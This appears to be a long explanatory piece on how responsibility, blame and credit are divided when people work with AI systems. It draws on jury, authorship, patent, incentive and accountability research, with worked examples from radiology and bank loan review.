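A jury cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so jurors who blame the AI must shift that blame to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in two cases each, from a set that included a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. At first, participants could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, or the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

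Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript but different second answers:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B kept the other parties' shares in their original proportions. Participant C took some blame away from the company and gave more to the victim and the user.

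In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received blame that could have gone to the company. This figure includes people like participant B, whose answers count as a shift only if the company ought to answer for everything its AI does. The stricter measure, which counts only people like participant C, gives 27 per cent. Even that may be too high, because some people change their answers whenever they are asked twice, and no comparison group answered twice without the explanation. The shift still matters to victims, because any fault assigned to them can reduce their compensation.

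The researchers also told some participants about all-or-nothing rules, under which a small change in the percentages can decide whether a victim receives any money. Only about 4 per cent of these participants' answers crossed such a threshold, compared with 2 per cent among participants who were not told about the rules. One participant raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly the level that made it liable for the full damages. The participant justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the vignette mentioned no such promise.

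### What a vignette cannot show

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the scan, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Any of these differences could weaken or strengthen the effects. For example, no expert told Bernstein's participants how hard the bleed was to see, which might matter more than anything about the AI. They also judged only the radiologist, so the experiments show when people think she was careless, but not how they would divide the blame among her, the hospital and the company.

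Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that the verdict a jury would probably reach still affects the settlement, so the experiments are relevant to those claims too. They are less relevant to England, where a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury.

The evidence about co-workers is even more limited. Participants in the bank experiments imagined having a colleague and had nothing to lose by accepting blame. Someone who might be fired could answer very differently. Most of the five people at the Israeli dairy blamed the operator. They knew the job, but they were also judging a hypothetical incident.

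### When agreement is the safer choice

An organisation cannot assume that people will blame whoever its policy names. A hospital may make its manager responsible for the night rota, yet colleagues who think about the missed bleed will picture a radiologist who could have looked again. Participants in these experiments were not told about such a policy, so nobody knows how far it would change their judgment. But Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that the hospital could include questions about the manager, the purchasing committee and the company on its incident form, as well as the radiologist and the software. People filling in the form would then probably blame the radiologist less automatically.

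The larger danger is that fear of blame changes the decision itself. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because others will use a mistaken disagreement against them. The patient then goes through unnecessary tests and anxiety. The harm could be worse in the case his team used. If the flag had been a false alarm and the radiologist had accepted it, a patient with a blocked artery might have gone without t-PA.

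Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI's recommendation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, however, only 3 of 20 interviewees raised this concern, and 2 thought AI would help them justify their decisions. Neither set of interviews shows that the concern makes clinicians agree with AI more often.

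The malpractice experiments all concern patients who came to harm. A radiologist who rightly overrules a false alarm will never appear in such a case, because nobody sues her. A hospital that reviews only the cases that end in a complaint will likewise see her mistaken overrides and none of her correct ones. It could instead follow up a sample of all the scans on which she and the software disagreed, and count the patients who had needless tests because she accepted a false flag. She would then be accountable for wrongly agreeing with the software as well as for wrongly overruling it.

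## Who gets credit when the decision goes well

When a radiologist finds a faint bleed because the software flagged it, her colleagues may not know whether to praise her or the software. Philosophers have asked what makes a good result somebody's achievement, and whether people who work with AI have fewer achievements of their own.

### The argument for achievement gaps

The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, retired in 2019, three years after losing 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind. He said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, open with his retirement and argue that ordinary workers face a similar loss. Their argument has four steps:

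1. Achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful.
2. The size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how far the person caused it by more than luck, what it cost them, and whether they acted voluntarily.
3. Automation tends to reduce the first three.
4. People can therefore lose achievements at work even if they keep their jobs.

Danaher and Nyholm weigh the four factors together. A lottery winner caused their own wealth by buying the ticket, but did not achieve it, because the result was pure luck. Cost includes past training as well as effort on the day. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but has trained for years.

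The third step depends on how people and machines divide the work.

| Form of collaboration | Example | Effect on achievement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisory: people plan and machines carry out the plan | Engineers design a car that robots build | Smallest loss, but few workers get such jobs |
| Maintenance: people keep the machines running | Technicians repair the robots | Their work only supports the valuable activity |
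| Order-following: machines plan and people carry out the plan | A warehouse worker follows a route that an algorithm chose | The worker loses independence and creativity |

Even supervisors lose some credit if the machine finds its own methods. AlphaGo's designers, for example, built the program but did not work out its winning moves.

The radiologist who looks again at a flagged scan fits none of these forms exactly. Finding the bleed is valuable, and she needed skill to confirm it. But the software showed her where to look, so she did less than if she had found it unaided.

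Danaher and Nyholm consider the objection that the effort only moves elsewhere. An Uber driver no longer has to search for passengers, but may drive longer hours and work harder to please them. They answer that some of this extra effort is pointless, and that effort spent on less valuable tasks does not make up for the loss.

Daniel Tigard's reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* (2021), accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the idea of a "gap" rests on conceptual ambiguities. The comparison with responsibility gaps is loose. A harmed patient lacks something when no one can fairly answer for the harm, but it is less clear that anyone has been wronged when software finds a bleed with little human help and nobody receives praise.

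Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may produce some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce opportunities for achievement overall. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the weak claim, but supporting the strong one would also require counting the achievements that AI makes possible, such as a proof that a mathematician could not have finished alone.

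Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses. Employers could strengthen other sources of meaning, such as autonomy and companionship, or leave part of the product for people to make, for example by having workers carve their own designs into machine-made furniture. People could also take pride in what a team achieves, or look for achievement outside work. Team credit suits the hospital best, since the engineers, the purchasing committee and the radiologist all helped to find the bleed. However, Danaher and Nyholm warn that shared credit may mean little to people who feel their part was marginal.

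### Why blame is easier to earn than credit

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a letter to a patient and sends it unread. She is to blame if the letter gives the wrong dose, but she deserves little credit if it is excellent. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use AI can deserve full blame for bad results but less than full credit for good ones, because blame requires only recklessness or negligence, while credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice.

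These standards are older than AI. A driver who causes a crash by looking at a phone is to blame, but people rarely praise a driver for arriving safely. AI makes this difference matter more because it lets people produce good work with little effort.

The asymmetry is strongest for careless users. A doctor who reads the letter closely and corrects the dose has used skill and deserves credit for the correction. Readers can likewise credit Porsdam Mann and colleagues with the argument of their article. They used ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document, but they wrote their own manuscript from some of its themes and disclosed what they had done.

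Experiments suggest that the public also treats praise and blame differently. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy asked 940 people to judge a driver who used an AI assistant that spoke, an AI assistant that vibrated the steering wheel, or an aid without AI. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were just tools, yet held them partly responsible for what happened. They did not hold the aid without AI responsible.

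The AI assistants also received more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one. Bahrami suggests that people relax their standards when nobody is hurt. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

In Nyilasy and colleagues' bank experiments, people gave an employee more of the blame when the teammate was an AI. Together, the two studies suggest that a person may share the praise with an AI but get extra blame because it was involved. The studies' tasks and scales were too different to show how large the combined effect would be for one worker.

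The kind of AI also affects how much credit users get. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about users of language models. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text when they used a personalised model rather than a standard one. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants also assigned more blame for using any language model than for using none.

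### Lower pay and lower ratings

Workers who get less credit can also be paid less. In studies that Jin Kim and three colleagues reported in 2025, more than 3,000 participants decided how much to pay workers. They paid less to workers who had used AI, even when the quality of the work was the same. This happened both in imagined cases and when participants paid real gig workers with real money. Participants thought that AI users deserved less credit. The effect was weaker when a contract made it harder to cut pay, so freelancers may be at greater risk of lower pay than permanent staff.

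Two other studies from 2025 measured how using AI affects people's reputations. Reif, Larrick and Soll, in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and observers did rate AI users as lazier and less competent. Acar, Gai and colleagues described an experiment in *Harvard Business Review* in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower. The drop was 13 per cent for female authors and 6 per cent for male authors.

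A lower rating can be fair. An employer who wants to know whether an engineer can work without AI learns less from code that AI helped to write. But that reason doesn't justify paying less for a finished product of the same quality, or penalising women about twice as much as men. Such penalties give workers a reason to hide their use of AI. The penalties may shrink as more people use it.

### Authors and inventors must be human

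The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to contribute to the design of the research or to its data, help write the paper, approve the final version, and be accountable for the work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a language model can arguably meet the first two of these criteria but not the last. *Nature* and *Science* refuse to list AI as an author for this reason, and in 2023 the committee also ruled out chatbots as authors.

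This rule ties credit to blame, since nobody can claim authorship without agreeing to answer for mistakes, but it does not guarantee that the credit is deserved. If AI did most of the work, the person who signs the paper is accountable for it but may not have contributed enough to meet the first two criteria. In that case, a strict editor would have to conclude that nobody qualifies as the paper's author.

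Courts have had to decide whether patent law can credit an AI as an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor on patent applications in several countries. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in 2023.

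These rulings left open how much a person must contribute when AI helps. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office advised that a person's contribution had to be significant. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and returned to the traditional test of whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and complete idea of it in mind. AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment. If an AI system produced the complete idea and a person only recognised its value, there may be no valid inventor. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate their part, and an examiner who sees only the application will struggle to detect the exaggeration.

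### Explaining the proof on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces this problem with mathematical proofs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers feared that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. For the 2027 conference, they therefore adopted these rules as experiments:

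- Each author may appear on at most five papers.
- Papers are public and carry the authors' names.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose how.
- An author must explain each paper in a video.

STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every author must be human and is responsible for the submission. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author should present the main ideas and difficulties of the proof in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

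This makes understanding a condition of credit, but a recording is a weak test of it, because an author could learn a script that AI wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. A ten-minute live interview would be harder to fake, though the committee would have struggled to hold one for every paper. Each of the two previous conferences had about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list in November had 1,665 papers, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap.

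Understanding a proof is also different from discovering it. A lecturer may explain a theorem better than the person who first proved it. The video can show that an author is able to answer for the paper, while the disclosure of AI use is meant to show what the author contributed.

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, chose a cruder filter for 2027. Each author may submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. This is easier to enforce, but it favours reputation over understanding, because a newcomer who can explain two good papers may submit only one of them.

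### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, called ART, includes an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA and sits beside a row of DNA repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

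*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes what Claude and the people involved each did. People gave Claude one brief, to find new systems of a particular enzyme type in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Claude agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists later showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme was active, and did not know what the system does.

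Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports him saying that his team had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Claude in its research for the last three. The team had not published its findings. He worried that what the team told Claude had helped train later versions. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

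Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on users' input and that its biology team had no access to such records.

The Copenhagen team could have found the system first without publishing it, and Anthropic could still have found it independently. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, because others can then check the result and build on it. By that custom, Anthropic has the stronger claim to priority, but the Copenhagen team's four years of work are no less of an achievement.

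The main disagreement is about influence, and different evidence would settle each part of it. An independent auditor with access to the training data could check whether it included the team's conversations. Reviewing the brief and the session logs could reveal how closely people steered the agents. Neither check would explain why Anthropic's scientists chose this family of enzymes, a choice that narrowed the search before any agent began. If the agents had as little direction as Anthropic describes, its scientists deserve credit for that choice and for the laboratory tests, but little for spotting the repeats.

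### Credit for overruling the machine

People can take time to investigate a disputed discovery, but a radiologist judges each scan within minutes. Fear of blame may already push her to agree with the software, and if she gets no credit for catching its mistakes, she has no reward to weigh against the risk of being blamed for disagreeing.

Invented penalties show how strong the effect can be. Suppose she loses 10 points with her employer for a wrong override but only 2 for accepting a wrong result, because everyone else would have accepted it too. She gains nothing for a correct override. It is then in her interest to overrule the software only if she is more than 83 per cent sure it is wrong. If she gained 8 points for a correct override, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. The right threshold for patients depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which these penalties don't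 reflect.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, argue that organisations should encourage people to override or refine AI recommendations and then compare their decisions with the outcomes. They warn that badly designed feedback could make people more cautious. Pay systems also tend to reward effort and output, and a manager who oversees more people may not notice one person's good judgment. Lou and colleagues are proposing a research agenda and have no results showing that rewarding good judgment improves decisions.

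Hospitals could extend their existing schemes for recognizing good decisions to cover disagreements with AI. Some give "good catch" awards to staff who stop a mistake before it reaches a patient, and some radiology departments circulate "great calls", cases where a colleague spotted something difficult. But these schemes depend on somebody noticing the good decision, and when someone rejects a false alarm, there is little to notice unless the hospital follows up.

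A bonus for every override would be a mistake, since the students in Douer and Meyer's study already overruled accurate software too often. A better scheme would award points by comparing the radiologist's estimate with the software's. Suppose the software puts the chance of a bleed at 30 per cent and she puts it at 80. The hospital scores each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 means a bleed and 0 means none. If there is a bleed, the software's error is 0.49 and hers is 0.04, so she gains the difference, 0.45 points. If there is no bleed, she loses 0.55 points. Copying the software earns nothing, and on average she does best by giving her honest estimate.

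The hospital would have to average these scores over many scans, because a single good call may be luck. It would also need to find out what happened to untreated patients. A careful reader who usually agrees with good software would score too low, as she would on Douer and Meyer's measure, so the hospital would need another way to recognise her care.

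## Whether being answerable improves the decision

Organisations hold reviewers answerable for an AI system's mistakes in the hope that they will check its work. Whether this succeeds depends partly on what a check costs and how much it saves. Suppose a bank's AI system drafts loan decisions, and an employee can check each draft before it goes out. A check costs her €15 in time and effort. One draft in 100 is wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the bank €20,000. A check is worth an average of 1/100 × 1/2 × €20,000 = €100 to the bank, so the bank wants her to make it.

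If she bears 10 per cent of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, a check saves her only €10. The check costs her €15, so she does not make it. As the AI system improves, she must bear a larger share of the loss before a check saves her more than it costs.

| Wrong drafts | Value of a check to the bank | Share of the loss at which she starts to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | €100 | 15% |
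| 1 in 200 | €50 | 30% |
| 1 in 500 | €20 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 | More than the whole loss |

At one error in 1,000, a check costs more than it saves, so it is not worthwhile for anyone. But a check would be worth €100 again if each error cost €200,000. The model leaves out conscience and pride in good work, which lead many people to check even when they face no penalty for errors.

### Why dividing the loss weakens everyone's incentive

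Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed the general form of this problem. When people share what their team produces, a member who works harder does all the extra work but gets only part of the benefit. To have the right incentive, each member would have to lose €1 for every €1 the team loses. In a team of two, those penalties would total €2, but two people who divide the loss between them pay only €1 in total.

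Suppose one draft in 500 contains an error that costs €20,000, and two employees' checks each catch the half of the errors that the other misses. Each check saves an average of €20 and costs €15, so the bank wants both. If the employees split the loss equally, each check saves the person who makes it only €10, so neither employee checks. Each would have to bear at least 75 per cent of the loss to make checking worthwhile, which means that together they would pay at least €30,000 for a €20,000 error.

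Holmstrom's solution has someone outside the team, such as an owner, run a scheme in which rewards and penalties need not add up to the team's output. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that this scheme does not generally produce the ideal effort when members dislike risk. For example, an employee who could lose €15,000 over one missed error might refuse the job.

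Methods that divide responsibility for a harm into shares, such as Mu and Najib's, are therefore a limited guide to penalties. A penalty proportional to someone's share can be too small to make that person careful next time, even if the share fairly describes what they contributed.

### Paying for accuracy, and planting errors

The bank could instead reward correct decisions. When the AI makes one error in 100 drafts, a check changes the result only once in 200, so the bonus would have to be €3,000 for every correct decision. At one error in 1,000, it would have to be €30,000. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds for any payment that rises with the accuracy of the submitted work, including payments based on random spot checks and bonuses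 for a high overall score.

The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. A bank that could fine its employee would need to charge €30,000 per error at the lowest error rate in the table, which is more than the error costs.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors in a small random fraction of tasks. The employer, who knows the right answer to these tasks, shows the worker a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. If the bank planted an error in one draft in 50, a bonus of €1,500 for each one caught would just cover the cost of checking, because 1/50 × 1/2 × €1,500 is €15. The same bonus would cover that cost however accurate the AI system became.

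Workers must not be able to recognise the planted errors. The employer can reuse the AI's real mistakes, as a hospital could by mixing old scans into its night queue. These look natural but may be in short supply. Altering correct answers is easier but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Planting errors also cannot justify a check that costs more than it saves. At one real error in 1,000, the bank would pay €15 for a check that saves it €10.

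Concentrating the checks can solve that problem. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose all the errors in the bank's drafts occur among applicants with irregular incomes, who make up a tenth of all applicants. If the overall error rate is one in 1,000, the rate for this group is one in 100. Checking one of their drafts is then worth €100, and the employee does not need to check the rest.

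### Expecting to explain oneself

Most reviewers never personally pay for an error, but they expect to explain it to a manager or a tribunal, which can change how they think. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, asks about their reasoning and has not revealed its own view.

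People who must answer for a decision tend to move towards what their audience wants if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability could lead participants to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to. It also made them more confident, whether or not they were right.

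The radiologist knows before she reads a scan that she may have to explain her report, so this expectation can improve her reading. But if her manager has made clear that he wants a short queue, being accountable to him may make her faster instead of more careful. An inquiry after the missed bleed comes too late to improve her reading of that scan, and the threat of punishment gives her a reason to defend what she reported.

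### Pilots and students with automated aids

Psychologists working with NASA measured how often people make mistakes by relying on a machine. In one experiment, which Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had a program that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of them. Students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

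On six other occasions, the program's recommendation contradicted the instruments. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the program was not. They still responded correctly to more events overall than the students without the program (88.7 compared with 83.7), so removing it would have made performance worse.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, unless they were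 accountable.

Professionals reacted differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A plausible reason for the difference between the groups is that students normally answer to nobody for such a task, while pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers. If so, reminding a radiologist that she is responsible for her reports will probably achieve little.

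Accountability may also work better against some forms of automation bias than others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer who expects to be questioned has a reason to look at the evidence. If she believes the machine's judgment is better than her own, she may still follow it after looking, so she needs information about where the machine fails.

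### Trials with newer AI systems

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people who reviewed AI-generated work. In one, participants checked four social media posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contained false claims, one that the shop was open around the clock and the other that every order came with free shipping. Some participants had to verify everything, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others had to make only a basic check, and no manager reviewed their work.

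People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and people with higher scores were more likely to approve the false posts. This analysis uses how accountable people felt rather than the instructions they were randomly assigned, so it can't rule out that careful people feel more accountable to begin with. The instructions also raised felt accountability only slightly, from 5.63 to 6.07 on a seven-point scale.

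An experiment about a customer refund varied the workload only by telling participants about other urgent requests. Feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complex and the described workload was heavy. This might suggest that accountability helps most when people are busy, although the other requests did not take up any of the participants' time.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offered money for independent judgment instead of making people explain themselves. They start from a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer without working on the problem:

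P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(human) are the probabilities that the AI and the person would be right. λ is the effort of working independently, γ is the reward for a correct answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If λ is 1 and γ and β add up to 10, a person will accept advice from an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are.

In the trial, 180 people had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. They could accept the AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for solving any image correctly. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

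| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but partly because some participants, by their own account, chose to solve images just to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant overall differences in accuracy, but these amount to only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too little to establish with 60 people in each group. The gain of about seven points on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising,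 although people in that group reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images than those without a bonus.

### Answering for the method or the result

An organisation can judge a reviewer by how she worked or by how her decisions turned out. Most laboratory research favoured judging the method, because people who answer for results may become anxious or cling to failing plans. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, suspected that this applied mainly to short, stable tasks, and tested the idea in a ten-month forecasting tournament.

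Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 questions about events such as a North Korean missile test. Half of the process score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and citing links. The other half came from how other forecasters rated each person's written explanations.

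Forecasters held accountable only for accuracy were the most accurate. The group's average forecast had an error score of 0.277, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong), compared with 0.297 for the group accountable for both accuracy and process and 0.330 for the group accountable only for process. However, the process group wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

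In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored 0.411 and people accountable for accuracy scored 0.282. The two groups were not well matched, and the group without accountability also received no training or feedback. Training made no significant difference elsewhere in the study, but feedback may explain much of the gap.

Le and Kunz found some support for judging people by their results in an experiment about a warranty claim. When participants' employer would judge them on following the procedure, the more complacent ones were more inclined to use a mistaken AI-written letter. There was no significant link between complacency and this inclination when the employer would judge them on the result.

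Judging people by results works only if the results are evidence about the person. Forecasters in the tournament learned the answers to about three of their questions a month, and each answer was informative. A reviewer of accurate AI rarely gets such evidence. Suppose two bank employees each handle 1,000 drafts a year, of which one in 1,000 is wrong on average. The employee who never checks has a 37 per cent chance of letting no errors through that year, while the employee who checks every draft and catches half of the errors has a 39 per cent chance of letting at least one through, so the bank could easily reward the wrong employee.

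Planted errors would show much sooner which employee checks. With 20 in a year, the employee who checks would catch about ten and the other none. Counting the errors caught directly measures how well each employee checks, so neither can score well by filling in forms or score badly through bad luck.

### Handing over the decision to avoid the blame

Someone who expects blame for a decision can also avoid making it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this in *Shifting the Blame*, with students in Zurich who played in groups of four. A decider could divide 20 points fairly, 5 to each player, or unfairly, 9 each to himself and a deputy and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the deputy. In some groups, one of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

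When punishment was possible, 56 per cent of deciders delegated, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could punish. Delegating protected them, because a decider who chose the unfair division lost 4.27 points on average, but only 1.31 if his deputy chose it, in which case the deputy lost 3.96. In a version with ten rounds, deciders delegated more often as they gained experience.

Punishment still improved behaviour overall. Unfair divisions, including those that deputies chose, fell from 80 to 39 per cent of cases. An organisation should therefore keep accountability in place and expect people to try to escape it.

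Another version of the game is closer to delegating to a machine. The decider could let a die make the choice, with a 40 per cent chance of the unfair division. When the die produced the unfair division, he lost 2.98 points in punishment, about a third less than the 4.64 he lost when he chose it himself. Hardly any of the difference fell on the deputy, who had no say.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were when a machine reported them and participants only set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. The result suggests that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. It does not show that people use AI to escape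 blame from others, because these participants did not face punishment by other players.

An organisation can make delegation less attractive by holding people answerable for choosing to delegate and for the instructions they give. If a hospital manager sets software to keep the night queue of scans short, he should have to explain that goal, even though the software decided which scan came last.

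### When there is no time to check

Judging people by results works well for decisions they make often and whose outcomes they learn soon, such as whether to block a suspicious card payment. It works poorly for the radiologist, because missed bleeds are rare and may come to light months later. If she answered only for harm, she might also follow the software too readily, since mock jurors blame a radiologist more if she contradicted the software when it was right. For decisions like hers, the evidence supports testing people with planted errors and having them explain a random sample of their reports to an informed colleague.

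Being answerable doesn't improve the employee's decisions if she has no time to check. In the bank example, suppose so many applicants are waiting that each check delays other urgent cases, raising its true cost from €15 to €120. At one error in 100, the check is still worth only €100, so she should skip it even if she bears the whole loss from an error. A harsher penalty could make her check anyway, which would delay applicants further down the queue.

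Giving people more time can also help where warnings do not. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in an AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before making a final decision. They relied on it less when it was wrong, and their decisions became more accurate. The pause did not depend on fear of punishment. But on 100 scans it would add about 17 minutes to a shift, and without extra staff the queue would grow. Penalizing the radiologist cannot give her more time, which is another reason to make the manager answerable for the rota.

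## Learning from failures without driving them underground

The hospital manager can fix the night rota only if he learns that it is causing missed bleeds. He depends on other people to tell him, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet. To learn from the missed bleed, the hospital would have to complete five steps.

1. Someone notices the failure. A scan the next day shows the bleed, and a doctor compares it with the one from the night before.
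2. Someone reports it to a person who investigates errors.
3. The investigator explains it. Perhaps the technician used thick slices, the software gave the scan a low score, and the radiologist had two minutes to read it.
4. The explanation reaches people who can change each cause. The manager controls the rota, the head of radiology controls the scanner settings, and the company controls the software.
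5. Someone checks whether the changes worked, for example by adding old scans with known bleeds to an ordinary night's queue.

Unclear responsibility tends to break the fourth step. If the hospital treats the miss as the radiologist's error, it has no reason to tell the company. Suppose a software update causes one extra missed bleed a year at each of 200 hospitals. No single hospital could distinguish that from bad luck, but the company could if it heard about all 200.

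Something similar happened in aviation in December 1974, when a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had the job of warning other airlines.

Holding people responsible too harshly disrupts the second step. A radiologist who discovers her own mistake is safer staying silent if she expects to lose her job for reporting it. Fear can also damage the third step, because it leads people to defend what they did. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that encouraging people to report more incidents drives a cycle of continuous improvement. That can happen only if somebody acts on the reports.

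### How aviation protects people who report

After the TWA crash, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what they wrote. The Federal Aviation Administration, which has that power, agreed to waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

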